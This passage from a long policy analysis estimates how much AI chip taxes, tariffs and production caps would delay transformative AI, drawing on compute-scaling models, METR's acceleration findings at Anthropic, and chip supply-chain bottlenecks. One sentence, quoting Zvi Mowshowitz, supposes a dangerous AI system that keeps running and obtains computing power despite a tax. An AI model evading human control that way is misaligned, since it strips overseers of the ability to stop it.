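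The period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without limits, it lasts 18 months, a figure that the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives "for the sake of example". Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), lists the elasticity and compute growth as assumptions. Any delay calculated from the law therefore depends on assumed values and is not an empirical estimate.

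Gan does not calculate the effect of a chip limit, but the law makes it easy to do so. To get from one milestone to the other, a laboratory needs a fixed total of research effort, where each month contributes the square root of the research compute then available. The boost from AI affects how far each unit of effort carries the laboratory at a given capability, and a chip limit does not change that, so φ cancels out. If a policy leaves a fraction *s* of compute throughout and its growth continues, the new duration *T* in months satisfies

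2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 1 + (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1)/√*s*

With half the compute, *T* is 22.1 months, a delay of about 4 months. If compute stops growing when the period begins, the laboratory supplies the same effort every month and needs 31.7 months, a delay of about 14. Removing 99 percent of the compute throughout the period gives a delay of about 33 months. As a check, the law gives a 12-month delay when the research share falls from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, which matches Gan's own simulation of that rule.

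The middle column of the next table uses Gan's elasticity. The other two columns show how the delays change if research responds more weakly or more strongly to compute, with the unrestricted period kept at 18 months.

| Limit during the whole period | Delay at ε = ¼ | Delay at ε = ½ | Delay at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute halved | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Compute growth halved | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
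| Compute growth stopped | 6 months | 14 months | 43 months |
| 90% of compute removed | 10 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 99% of compute removed | 22 months | 33 months | 39 months |

Halving compute causes a delay of 3 to 5 months in every column, close to the simple formula's 3.4. So if the tax halves compute, the forum participant's estimate of "months" for a doubled chip price depends little on who or what does the research. The delay from a freeze, however, varies sevenfold across the columns.

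The delay also depends on how long the period would have lasted without restrictions. Gan repeats the main results with an unrestricted period of 36 months. With an elasticity of one half, halving compute still delays the end of this longer period by only about 5 months, while a freeze delays it by about 7 years. A freeze takes away far more compute in this case, because an unrestricted laboratory's compute would have grown 64-fold by the end of the longer period, compared with 8-fold in the shorter one.

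These figures assume that the limit applies in full to the laboratory's research chips. At the start of Gan's scenario, 45 percent of compute serves customers and 5 percent goes to safety research. A laboratory that lost half its chips could keep the same amount of compute for capability research by ending both other uses, though it would lose its revenue.

A freeze on world chip production has a similar gap, because the leading developers could still grow by taking over chips from others. Based on their shares in late 2025, the top five could have grown 2.6-fold by taking over all the rest. If a laboratory in Gan's scenario grew by that factor at its usual pace and only then stopped, the delay would fall from 14 months to about 3. This room to grow is shrinking, and once it is gone, a freeze would affect research almost immediately.

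### What happened at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

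If this result is right, progress can speed up considerably without a matching rise in training compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives the strongest reading of the result, that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. In that case, a limit on new chips would have almost no time to work.

The estimate is uncertain, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

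More importantly for a chip limit, Anthropic was not as short of chips as a drastic cap would make it. It could also have run many more experiments without its final training runs growing any faster.

Tadepalli (2026) builds an objection on this point in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45 percent of the resulting acceleration. METR's 80 percent then splits into about 44 percent for AI labour and 36 percent for the compute added alongside it. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict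 research compute.

The split is based on Anthropic's incentives, because outsiders do not know how much its experimental compute grew. A company that is turning customers away may not add research chips in proportion, since those chips could serve customers instead. If Anthropic added fewer, AI labour explains more of the speedup. But the basic objection still holds, because METR observed faster research at a company whose compute was growing, which is weak evidence about research with a fixed or shrinking supply.

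Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to make labour 1.8 times as productive to keep research at its old speed with half the compute. The required gain rises to 6.6 times after a 90 percent cut and 43 times after a 99 percent cut. A fourfold gain, which Anthropic's staff reported, would offset the halving but not the 90 percent cut. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that the model helped staff as much as working four times faster at everything would. Even if research returned to its old speed, developers would still have less compute for the training run itself.

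In a July 2026 note, a researcher at METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of research and development, because labour is only one of the inputs. Greenblatt's formula gives almost the same answer, since 3.5<sup>0.55</sup> is 2.0, though the two estimates may well share assumptions.

### Can labour replace compute?

In all these formulas, enough labour can make up for a laboratory's lost compute. That is wrong if every worthwhile idea needs an experiment of a certain size, because research on frozen compute then hits a ceiling however clever the AI is. The formulas could also understate how far labour can replace compute, since a good enough researcher might predict results that others have to test.

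*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure this from changes in the relative price of researchers and chips was inconclusive. The weights on labour and compute are just as uncertain. A company that spends sensibly should divide its budget according to how much each input contributes. An older estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models therefore suggests a labour weight of one third, whereas the OpenAI estimate used by Whitfill and colleagues gives two thirds. The corresponding compute weights are two thirds and one third, and Gan's elasticity of one half lies between them. That value is reasonable for now, and it implies that halving experimental compute slows the search for methods by about 30 percent.

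A METR experiment described in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that AI labour can already substitute for the rest. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model used in programmers' optimisation contests. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to have used up the easy ideas quickly. The result comes from one narrow task, and the curve showing the agents' progress is based on a single run.

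Other evidence suggests that AI could help algorithms keep improving when chips are scarce. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Good choices reduce the number of experiments needed, so this skill would be especially valuable under a chip limit.

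Algorithmic progress may depend as much on the scale at which new methods are used as on who discovers them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that methods for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If progress so far has relied on ever larger training runs, developers limited to today's size would see smaller gains, even with as many researchers and experiments as before.

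But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting limit on compute, methods that get more out of small runs would be far more valuable, and laboratories would look harder for them. Academic groups already look for such methods to some extent. The paper raises this possibility as an objection to its own model of scale-dependent progress. Past gains at small scale may therefore be a poor guide to what a well-funded laboratory could achieve if it had no hope of a larger run.

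The efficiency gains of Chinese developers under export controls are an imperfect test of whether algorithms keep improving when chips are scarce, because those developers could learn from laboratories with more chips. Epoch AI lists three ways for a compute-poor laboratory to keep up: improve algorithms and data faster, copy innovations from the frontier, or train on the output of rivals' models. Only the first could take it past the frontier. A limit that bound every developer in the world would leave no better-supplied frontier laboratory to copy.

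## What a tax on AI chips does to the number bought

A government that taxes AI chips sets a price and leaves the quantity to buyers and sellers, so the loss of compute is uncertain. A surtax of 100 percent halves the number of chips bought only if sellers pass on the whole tax and buyers have a fixed budget that they spend only on chips. If those assumptions fail, the loss could be close to zero or well over half.

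### From the invoice to the data centre

AI chips need a data centre to run in, so buyers pay for more than the chips. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the cost of a data centre into computing hardware and the physical infrastructure that provides power, cooling and structural support. A chip tax leaves the price of the infrastructure unchanged.

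Hardware made up 78 percent of data-centre spending in 2024, including 61 percent for servers, according to a market report cited in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Chips are only part of that hardware. They can exceed 50 percent of an AI data centre's capital cost, counting memory and ordinary processors as well as AI chips, according to *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute.

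If the taxed chips make up half the cost of a data centre, a 100 percent tax raises its total price by 50 percent. A fixed construction budget then buys one-third less compute rather than one-half less, and the simple formula gives a delay of 2.0 months instead of 3.4.

CCIA does a similar calculation for a 25 percent US tariff on chips and servers. It multiplies the 78 percent hardware share by the 80 percent of hardware that the United States imports and by the tariff rate, which gives a 15.6 percent tax on data-centre construction. With a fixed budget, developers would buy 13.5 percent less new compute and be delayed by about three weeks.

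The effect of a tariff depends heavily on whether it covers servers, because most AI chips enter the United States already installed in them. CCIA estimates that exempting servers would cut the effective tax from 15.6 percent to about 4.7 percent. A tariff also misses chips made in domestic factories, whereas an excise tax would apply to every chip sold. CCIA estimates that production costs are 50 percent higher in Arizona than in Taiwan for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The difference is a small part of the selling price of a chip with a high profit margin, so even a 25 percent tariff could make Arizona the cheaper source, although the plant there is too small to replace imports soon.

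### How much the seller can absorb

CCIA assumes that sellers would pass on nearly the whole tariff, because they are few and buyers have no domestic alternative. But when sellers are few, they also earn large profits, from which they could pay the tax. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to 25 October 2026, which means that every $100 of goods it sold cost about $25 to produce. The company expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing.

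On a chip that sells for $100, Nvidia could therefore keep the buyer's price unchanged under a 100 percent tax. It would pay $50 in tax and keep $50, twice its production cost. It would start to lose money on production only at a tax rate of nearly 300 percent, or about 200 percent counting the quarter's $9.2 billion of operating expenses.

Whether Nvidia would do this depends on how demand responds to higher prices. By a textbook rule, a monopolist with spare capacity earns the most when its margin equals one divided by the price elasticity of demand. That elasticity is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by one percent. A margin of 74.8 percent implies an elasticity of about 1.34. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the monopolist earns the most by letting the buyer's price rise by the same percentage as the tax, so a 100 percent tax doubles the price and sales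 fall by 60 percent.

Suppose instead that demand is a straight line with the same elasticity at today's price. Buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, so Nvidia cuts its own price to keep them. The buyer pays about $113, Nvidia receives about $56, and sales fall by only 17 percent. The simple formula gives a delay of 4.5 months in the first case and less than one month in the second, although today's data would look the same in both.

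Nvidia is not a pure monopolist, and it has reasons to hold its prices below the maximum, such as keeping customers from designing their own chips. But the two cases show that we can't infer much about pass-through from a high margin without also knowing how demand behaves at prices nobody has yet paid.

### When the chips are sold out

In a shortage, the number of chips sold depends on how many factories can produce. Suppose factories can supply a million chips at a list price of $100, but buyers would take all of them even at $150. The extra $50 is scarcity profit. Buyers who pay the list price keep that profit, unless the seller raises the price to capture it. A 50 percent tax moves the profit to the government, and all one million chips still reach data centres.

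The AI chip market in 2026 looks largely limited by supply. The investor Tunguz quotes Alphabet's Sundar Pichai, who called his company "supply constrained", and Amazon's Andy Jassy, who expected demand to exceed capacity in both 2026 and 2027. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an October update from the trade group CCIA, argues that tariffs would raise costs and slow construction because critical inputs were already short. The shortage supports the claim about costs better than the claim about construction, because if a US tariff drives away some American buyers, others will take their chips and the number bought worldwide will barely change.

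Nobody publishes the size of the scarcity profit, and it can change quickly. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations* cites rental prices derived from trading on the prediction market Kalshi. The H100's price fell 41 percent from its May peak before recovering somewhat, while the newer B200's rose above its May level, to about $6.17 an hour. So a tax rate that only takes scarcity profit on new chips might deter buyers of older ones, and a rate that doesn't reduce the number of chips bought this year could reduce it substantially once supply catches up.

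Over several years, the tax also affects how much capacity the industry builds. Nvidia's supply commitments, which include orders for future production, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. If a tax takes away the profit that justifies such orders, suppliers will expand more slowly. But new chip factories take four to five years, so most of that effect would come too late to delay a milestone in the 2020s.

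### How strongly buyers respond

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI chips. The closest estimates are for information technology as a whole. ITIF cites a study by Cette and colleagues that found an elasticity of 1.3, but uses 1.15 in its own model because businesses are somewhat less sensitive to price than consumers. These estimates may not apply to AI chips, because they include goods such as laptops and office equipment, whose buyers are not competing to build the most capable model.

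ITIF also estimates the fall in purchases by multiplying the elasticity by the price rise, which is reasonable for its 22.6 percent increase but not for large taxes. With an elasticity of 1.15, purchases would reach zero when the price rose by 87 percent. A constant elasticity ε is a better assumption for large taxes. A tax rate *t* then divides purchases by (1 + *t*)<sup>ε</sup>, so at an elasticity of one, total spending including the tax stays fixed.

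CCIA's forecast implies a similar number. The group expects a 15.6 percent tax to make builders cancel, postpone beyond 2030 or move abroad about 20 percent of planned US capacity, an elasticity of about 1.3. The total combines three guesses:

| Who builds | Share of planned US spending | Share of their plans lost to the US | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies paying from their own profits | 60% | 10% | 0.6 |
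| Debt-financed developers and AI operators | 30% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 1.3 |

These are judgements by a group that opposes the tariff, not observed responses, and they include projects that would go to Canada or the Gulf instead. Even if the whole 20 percent disappeared from the world's supply, the delay would be about a month.

The difference between the first two rows is still plausible. CCIA notes that owners of debt-financed projects often expect a return of 11 to 19 percent, so a 15.6 percent rise in cost can use up almost all of it. A company like Google can cover the extra cost from its advertising profits. A tax could therefore shift compute towards the richest developers and delay them less than it delays the industry as a whole.

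Competition may keep the elasticity below one for a while, since a developer that expects to fall behind its rivals may raise its budget rather than buy fewer chips. The elasticity can't stay that low at very high tax rates. If it were one half, a tax that cut purchases to a twelfth would make buyers spend about 12 times as much on chips as before, including the tax. AI capital spending is already close to 1 percent of gross world product, and no plausible group of investors could pay for such an increase.

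### What rate buys one year?

Under the simple formula, delaying transformative AI by one year means cutting developers' compute by a factor of 11.6. If their budgets are fixed and sellers pass the full tax on to them, chips must cost 11.6 times as much, which takes a tax of roughly 1,050 percent. Under Gan's law, in which research slows when chips are scarce, the factor is 6.5 and the tax is roughly 550 percent. If all progress came from physical compute, the factor would be 3.3 and the tax would be 230 percent.

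| Price elasticity of demand | Simple formula | Gan's law | Physical compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13,200% | 4,100% | 990% |
| 0.7 | 3,200% | 1,350% | 450% |
| 1 (fixed budget) | 1,050% | 550% | 230% |
| 1.3 | 560% | 320% | 150% |
| 2 | 240% | 155% | 80% |

The spending problem just described affects the top rows, so the bottom three are more believable at such rates. With an elasticity of 1.3, the general figure for information technology, a year of delay requires a tax of between 320 and 560 percent in the first two models. No government has proposed a tax on AI chips close to that high.

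All these rates assume that sellers absorb none of the tax and that chips are the buyer's only cost. If chips are half the cost of a data centre and the total budget is fixed, the required tax rises to about 2,100 percent under the simple formula and about 1,100 percent under Gan's law. Scarcity profit raises it further, because the first part of the tax comes out of sellers' profit and doesn't reduce the number of chips bought.

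For a given tax, the delay in the simple formula is proportional to the elasticity:

delay in years = ε × ln(1 + *t*) / ln 11.6

A 100 percent surtax therefore delays AI by 1.7 months if the elasticity is 0.5, 3.4 months if it is 1, and 6.8 months if it is 2. The forum participant's answer of "months" is correct across this range, though "weeks" might be closer if chips are sold out or the seller absorbs the tax.

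The delay also takes time to build up, because the tax applies to new chips while developers keep the ones they already have. Suppose a 1,050 percent tax takes effect today, budgets stay fixed and no chips wear out. After one year, the world has 36 percent of the compute it would have had, which puts developers 5 months behind. After two years they are 9 months behind, and after three years, 11 months. For a milestone due in 2027, even this tax would cause less than half of the one-year delay.

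### Why the rate has to keep rising

A constant tax rate lowers the level of compute but not its growth rate, so once the delay has built up, keeping the tax for another decade does not lengthen it. Slowing growth requires a tax rate that rises every year. To halve the growth rate of world compute, to 1.8-fold a year, a government facing buyers with fixed budgets would have to tax new chips at about 180 percent in the first year, 410 percent in the second, 830 percent in the third and 1,590 percent in the fourth. With a demand elasticity of 1.3, the rates would rise from about 120 to 780 percent over the same four years. A legislature would have to approve each increase or adopt the whole schedule in advance, and buyers who knew the schedule would rush to order early.

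A fixed charge per H100-equivalent would rise as a percentage of the price, because AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. A charge equal to 100 percent of today's price would be about 370 percent of the price in five years. Since an H100-equivalent could never cost less than the charge, in the long run the amount of compute bought could grow only as fast as spending, and better chips would no longer add to that growth.

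### The US tariff of January 2026

The United States has taxed some AI chips since 15 January 2026, though hardly any of those American developers use. President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions for national security. The tariff covers chips within two narrow bands of processing speed and memory bandwidth. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, concludes that the likely targets are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

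Importers pay no tariff on chips for US data centres, and there are also exemptions for research, startups, repairs and the public sector, among others. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion worth of processing units entered the US in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid.

The tariff's main practical effect is to collect a charge on chip sales to China. Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. These chips are made abroad, but export rules require a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. Importers owe the tariff when the chips enter the country for the test. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out. The charge may raise little, since Nvidia's forecast for the quarter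 after October assumes no revenue from data-centre compute sales to China.

A broader tariff remains possible. The Commerce Department had recommended a narrow first phase followed by significant tariffs on more products, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). The department was due to update the president on the data-centre chip market by 1 July. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, noted in late August that it had not published an update, so builders were planning around an exemption that might disappear. In October, CCIA described the exemption as still under review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad tariff would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

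In late November, the government left semiconductors and IT equipment out of a separate set of tariffs on countries with excess industrial capacity, according to a Korean press report (안 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*).

The administration's stated aims for the tariff are national security and more domestic chip production. Delaying AI is not among them, and the data-centre exemption exists to protect the AI build-out, so the tariff is not a test of a tax meant to slow AI. It does show that customs officials can, at least on paper, define AI chips by their performance and charge a tariff on them.

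### Taxes that others have proposed

Most proposals aim to raise money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists two taxes on chips, a computer equipment tax and an AI chip tariff or export fee, alongside taxes on data centres, data, AI products and automation, but recommends no single option. The purposes include raising public revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and limiting corporate power. Of these, only discouraging speculative investment comes close to slowing AI development.

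The paper also notes that current US tax law favours AI investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A modest chip tax might do little more than cancel out these tax breaks.

Token taxes would charge for the use of AI rather than for chips. A token is a small unit of text or other data that a model processes. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas supports a token tax, and that Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow wants one on commercial uses to pay for apprenticeships. Senator Elizabeth Warren instead proposes taxing data centres' energy use to fund healthcare, jobs and education.

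A tax on tokens sold to customers would be a weak way to delay transformative AI. It would reduce sales and therefore the revenue that pays for future chips. But it would also make serving customers less profitable, and a developer can move chips from that work to research. Unless the tax also covered tokens that a company uses internally, the immediate effect might be more compute for research.

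Some supporters of a compute tax hope that more expensive computing will delay job losses, while others want to replace lost income-tax revenue, according to *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* from Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. The economist Simon Johnson belongs in the first group. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, quotes him calling the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Slowing automation is a different goal from delaying transformative AI, although a tax on all compute would affect both.

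The clearest proposal for delay came from a 2023 policy hackathon, where Sammet and Wale suggested taxing each training run according to the amount of training data and the model's number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), with an exemption for small models. They wanted to make general-purpose models very expensive while barely affecting models such as a skin-cancer detector. In their example, the fee for the model behind ChatGPT was $1 billion, which they estimated was 200 times its training cost.

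That tax targets dangerous development more precisely than a chip tax does, but inspectors would have to check what happened inside each data centre. The tax also depends on today's methods. If researchers get the same capability from half the parameters, the fee halves. Sammet and Wale proposed regular adjustments for this reason, so this is another tax whose rate would have to keep rising.

### Objections to a chip tax

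The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, quoted by Reason Foundation, compare taxing AI compute to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". A chip tax raises the cost of medical research and translation as well as frontier training. ITIF estimates that a 25 percent tariff on all semiconductors would reduce US economic growth by 0.19 percent in the first year and by 0.60 percent in the tenth. Even if the purpose is to slow progress, a uniform tax can be criticized as wasteful because it also applies to the large share of AI compute outside the leading laboratories, and it may affect the richest developers least.

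Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, objects that taxing AI in the United States would slow development there and send it elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a national tax, but it would be weak if all the main chip-buying countries adopted the tax. A tax collected from the few companies that make advanced chips would also be harder to avoid than one collected from data centres, but the governments of Taiwan and South Korea would have to agree to it.

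In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks who would make a dangerous AI system pay its taxes. This objection seems right for a tax on AI use, because a tax bill does not stop a system that is already running and can obtain computing power. A chip tax avoids the collection problem because the buyer pays before the chip runs anything, but it cannot stop a developer that is willing to pay.

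A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal raised a related problem. Carbon taxes work because a thousand drivers do roughly a thousand times the harm of one, so each can pay for their share. But if the first company to train a new generation of model could cause a catastrophe with a single training run, no tax rate per chip would match the harm, and the government would need to prevent the run. The objection is weaker if the government only wants more time, since each unbought chip adds a little to the delay.

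### Taxes or quantity limits

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a quantity. If the regulator knew exactly how firms would respond, the choice would not matter, because every tax rate would have a matching cap that led firms to buy the same number of chips. The results differ when the regulator misjudges how much it costs firms to cut back. If cutting back costs more than the regulator expected, a tax reduces purchases by less than planned, while a cap still reduces them by the required amount.

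Let *c* be the rate at which the cost of giving up one more unit of compute rises as firms give up more, and let *b* be the rate at which the benefit of one more unit falls. If both follow straight lines and the regulator's error about the cost has variance σ<sup>2</sup>, then

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ<sup>2</sup>(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*<sup>2</sup>

A tax is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a cap is better when *b* is larger. The size of the error determines how much the choice matters, but not which is better.

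Whether a tax or a cap is better for AI chips depends on what the government wants from the delay. If danger begins abruptly above some amount of compute, missing the target by a little does great harm, so *b* is large and the formula favours a cap. The same is true if safety researchers need a fixed amount of time and less would be of little use. If every extra month is worth about the same, *b* is negative and the formula favours a tax. This is because each halving of compute adds the same number of months of delay, so the benefit of removing one more chip rises as chips become scarcer.

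Weitzman's formula leaves out two features of the chip market that strengthen the case for a cap. First, it assumes that firms respond smoothly to any tax, but in a shortage a moderate tax may not reduce the number of chips bought at all. Second, it treats the regulator's decision as final. A government could monitor sales and raise a rate that proved too low, but by then a year's worth of extra chips would be running. Because the world's stock triples annually, the chips added in a year make up most of those in existence.

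A cap fixes the number of chips bought but leaves the price uncertain. A cap that halved purchases would double the price at an elasticity of one, quadruple it at one half and raise it by about 70 percent at 1.3. Chip sellers would keep the extra profit unless the government auctioned the right to buy or produce chips. An auction would raise about as much money for the government as a tax that reduced purchases by the same amount.

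A tax and a cap can also be combined. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on the compute that each AI company uses for research and development, with a progressive tax below it and a separate limit on individual training runs. The tax would discourage growth towards the cap, and the cap would hold even if the tax rate were far too low. The plan restricts research rather than chip purchases, so it would not limit customers' use. But regulators would have to distinguish research from serving customers on the same chips, which a tax or cap on the chips themselves does not require.

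## What a cap on chip production removes, year by year

A government that caps AI chip production knows in advance how many new chips will be made, which a tax cannot guarantee. It is harder to predict how much compute AI developers would lose, because they keep the chips they already have and can buy or rent more from other users.

### Where a government could set the cap

Making an AI chip takes several companies, some of which have few or no competitors. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. A factory then prints the design onto discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC does this for roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

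The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor running. SK Hynix leads this market, and Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the rest. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory together. TSMC does much of this packaging itself, and ASE, another Taiwanese company, is a large supplier.

The factories that make the processors and the memory rely on lithography machines that print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each one weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the supplement, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate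 the whole supply chain.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Effect of a cap at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (most AI chips), Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Limits sales at once, but new designers can enter |
| Fabrication | TSMC (about 90% of the most advanced chips), Samsung, Intel, China's SMIC | Limits output within months, but inspectors must tell AI chips from phone chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron (nearly all) | Limits output within months, but misses chips that use other memory |
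| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Limits output quickly, but new plants are easier to build than chip factories |
| EUV lithography | ASML (all) | Slows the growth of output over several years |

ASML is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain, but restricting its sales would be the slowest way to cut production, because the machines already in factories would keep working. Chipmakers could even make more AI chips by switching capacity from phone chips, since AI buyers pay more. A government that wants results within a year has to limit fabrication, memory or packaging.

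A cap on the number of chips removes less compute than a cap on H100-equivalents, because manufacturers can respond by making each chip more powerful. Suppose a government freezes the number of chips made each year, and each year's chips are 30 percent faster than the last. After three years the cap has removed 87 percent of the compute that would otherwise exist, compared with 91 percent under a freeze on H100-equivalents.

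According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, chip manufacturing is already becoming the main constraint on how fast companies can add compute. A cap slightly below current output would therefore reduce the number of chips immediately. The shortage also makes it less certain that compute would keep growing 3.3-fold a year without a cap.

### Old chips and new chips

To work out what a cap removes, set today's installed base to 1. Without a cap it grows to 3.3<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. If production stops completely and no chips wear out, it stays at 1, so

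share removed by a halt = 1 − 1/3.3<sup>*t*</sup>

A milder cap freezes annual output at last year's level. A year ago the installed base was 1/3.3, or about 0.3, so last year's output was about 0.7. Adding 0.7 every year gives

share removed by frozen output = 1 − (1 + 0.7*t*)/3.3<sup>*t*</sup>

| Time since the cap began | Installed base without a cap | Removed by a halt | Installed base with frozen output | Removed by frozen output |
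|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 45% | 1.3 | 26% |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 70% | 1.7 | 49% |
| 2 years | 10.9 | 91% | 2.4 | 78% |
| 3 years | 36 | 97% | 3.1 | 91% |
| 4 years | 119 | 99% | 3.8 | 97% |

Even a total halt in chip production would therefore take nearly four years to cut compute by over 99 percent, as the forum participant imagined. The cut is measured against the compute developers expected to have, so the percentage rises quickly even though they keep every chip they had at the start.

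The effect starts later than the table suggests. Sellers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were running. If sales had stopped then, the number running would still have grown by 25 to 67 percent as buyers installed what they had bought. That is equal to two to five months of normal growth. Unfinished wafers would add more chips, unless the government also stopped factories from completing them.

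Wear has the opposite effect. If a tenth of all chips failed each year, 73 percent of today's chips would still be running after a three-year halt in production. Owners would presumably also keep old chips longer than they do now, since no better ones would be available.

Assuming slower growth under laissez-faire changes the figures more, because it leaves less growth for a cap to remove. Cloud companies' spending plans are consistent with growth of only 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a halt removes 79 percent after two years instead of 91, and frozen output removes only 51 percent instead of 78.

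### Chips taken from other users

Frontier developers would lose less than the world as a whole, at least at first. The five largest used about 38 percent of the compute running at the end of 2025, so they could have increased their compute 2.6-fold by taking over the rest. That would have sustained growth of 3.3-fold a year, the rate without a cap, for almost 10 months.

Much of this could happen inside a few companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google and Meta develop frontier models themselves, and the other three rent chips to developers. Google could move chips from recommending videos to training models without outside permission or paying a higher price.

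A complete takeover is still an upper limit, because cloud customers have contracts, some of the chips are old or scattered across small sites, and many are profitable in their current use. If developers could reach only 71 percent of the world's compute, they could expand 1.9-fold, or about six months of growth, instead of 2.6-fold.

The next table shows how long each cap would delay a milestone if it took effect today. It assumes that methods improve 3.5-fold a year no matter how scarce chips are. In the "no takeover" columns, frontier developers keep their 38 percent share of world compute. In the "full takeover" columns, their compute keeps growing at the usual rate until they hold all of the world's compute.

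| Milestone due without a cap in | Halt, no takeover | Halt, full takeover | Frozen output, no takeover | Frozen output, full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 months | 2 months | 5 months | none |
| 2 years | 23 months | 14 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 3 years | 34 months | 25 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 5 years | 57 months | 48 months | 39 months | 30 months |

Freezing chip output barely delays a milestone one or two years away. Even a complete halt delays a milestone one year away by only a few months if developers can outbid everyone else. Chips already sold but not yet installed shorten the delays from a halt by two to five months, so the delay to a milestone one year away could disappear. If the milestone is five years away, the same halt delays it by about four years, and by more if research slows when experiments are scarce.

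In the first months of a cap, frontier AI development hardly slows, because frontier developers take over compute from users who can't match their bids, such as universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses. To avoid this, a government would have to limit what the largest developers do with chips as well as how many chips factories make.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

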